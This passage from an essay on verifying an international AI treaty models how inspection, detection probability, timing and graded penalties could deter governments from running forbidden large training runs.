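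Daley's remedies are meant to slow the cycle, since nothing would end it. Monitoring equipment should reveal only whether the inspected state is complying, and that state should be able to check what left the building. Nobody knows whether this can be done against a hostile state. Experts whom both sides trust should test possible ways of cheating and publish how uncertain the results are, but not instructions for cheating. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban later used, much longer than an AI treaty could wait.

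Governments could also agree before signing on how likely detection must be. They might require, for example, a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. Opponents could still call the standard too low, but they would have to argue against a number both governments had accepted, and describing another possible way to cheat would no longer be enough.

### Deterring a breach that inspectors might miss

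A government thinking about cheating doesn't need to be sure of getting caught to decide against it. Suppose a successful breach is worth *B* to it, getting caught would cost it *L*, and *q* is the chance of getting caught and punished. Cheating pays on average only if

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating, a 25 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a violation. Imperfect checks are therefore not enough reason to reject a treaty.

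But *q* is the chance that a breach is flagged, confirmed, and penalized. If a test flags 90 percent of breaches, investigators confirm half of those, and governments act on half of the confirmed cases, *q* is 22.5 percent, which is slightly too low. If the accused can block inspections and investigators confirm only a tenth of the flagged breaches, *q* falls to 4.5 percent. Improving the test from 90 to 99 percent would then add less than half a percentage point, while removing the power to block inspections could restore most of the 18 points lost.

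The more forbidden runs a secret programme needs, the more likely it is to be punished. If each run has an independent 22.5 percent chance of leading to punishment, a programme that needs four runs has a 64 percent chance of being punished at least once. For a state that needs only one run, the chance stays at 22.5 percent.

A government may also expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance and think that prize worth almost any risk. *B* could then be nine times *L*, and deterrence would require a 90 percent chance of punishment. Daley acknowledges that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to accept monitoring at all. Scher and colleagues consider the prize an illusion because they expect superintelligence to destroy whoever builds it. A leader who agreed with them would need little deterring, but one who signed the treaty under pressure and privately thought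 the danger exaggerated would be harder to deter.

Timing also limits deterrence. On 10,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three days, while the draft gives a state five days just to answer the first query. By the time inspectors arrived, the developer could have copied the model elsewhere. On 1,000 chips, the run would take 29 days, so a quick inspection could still interrupt it. For the larger site, the treaty would need monitoring that works during the run and penalties that remain effective after it ends.

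Those penalties have to be ones a government would really impose on uncertain evidence. Few leaders would bomb a data centre over a flag that is probably a mistake, and a rival knows this. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many small ones that never quite amount to proof. More frequent inspections, or a delay in approving the next training run, would do relatively little harm to an honest state after a false alarm, but a state that kept setting off alarms would be penalised each time.
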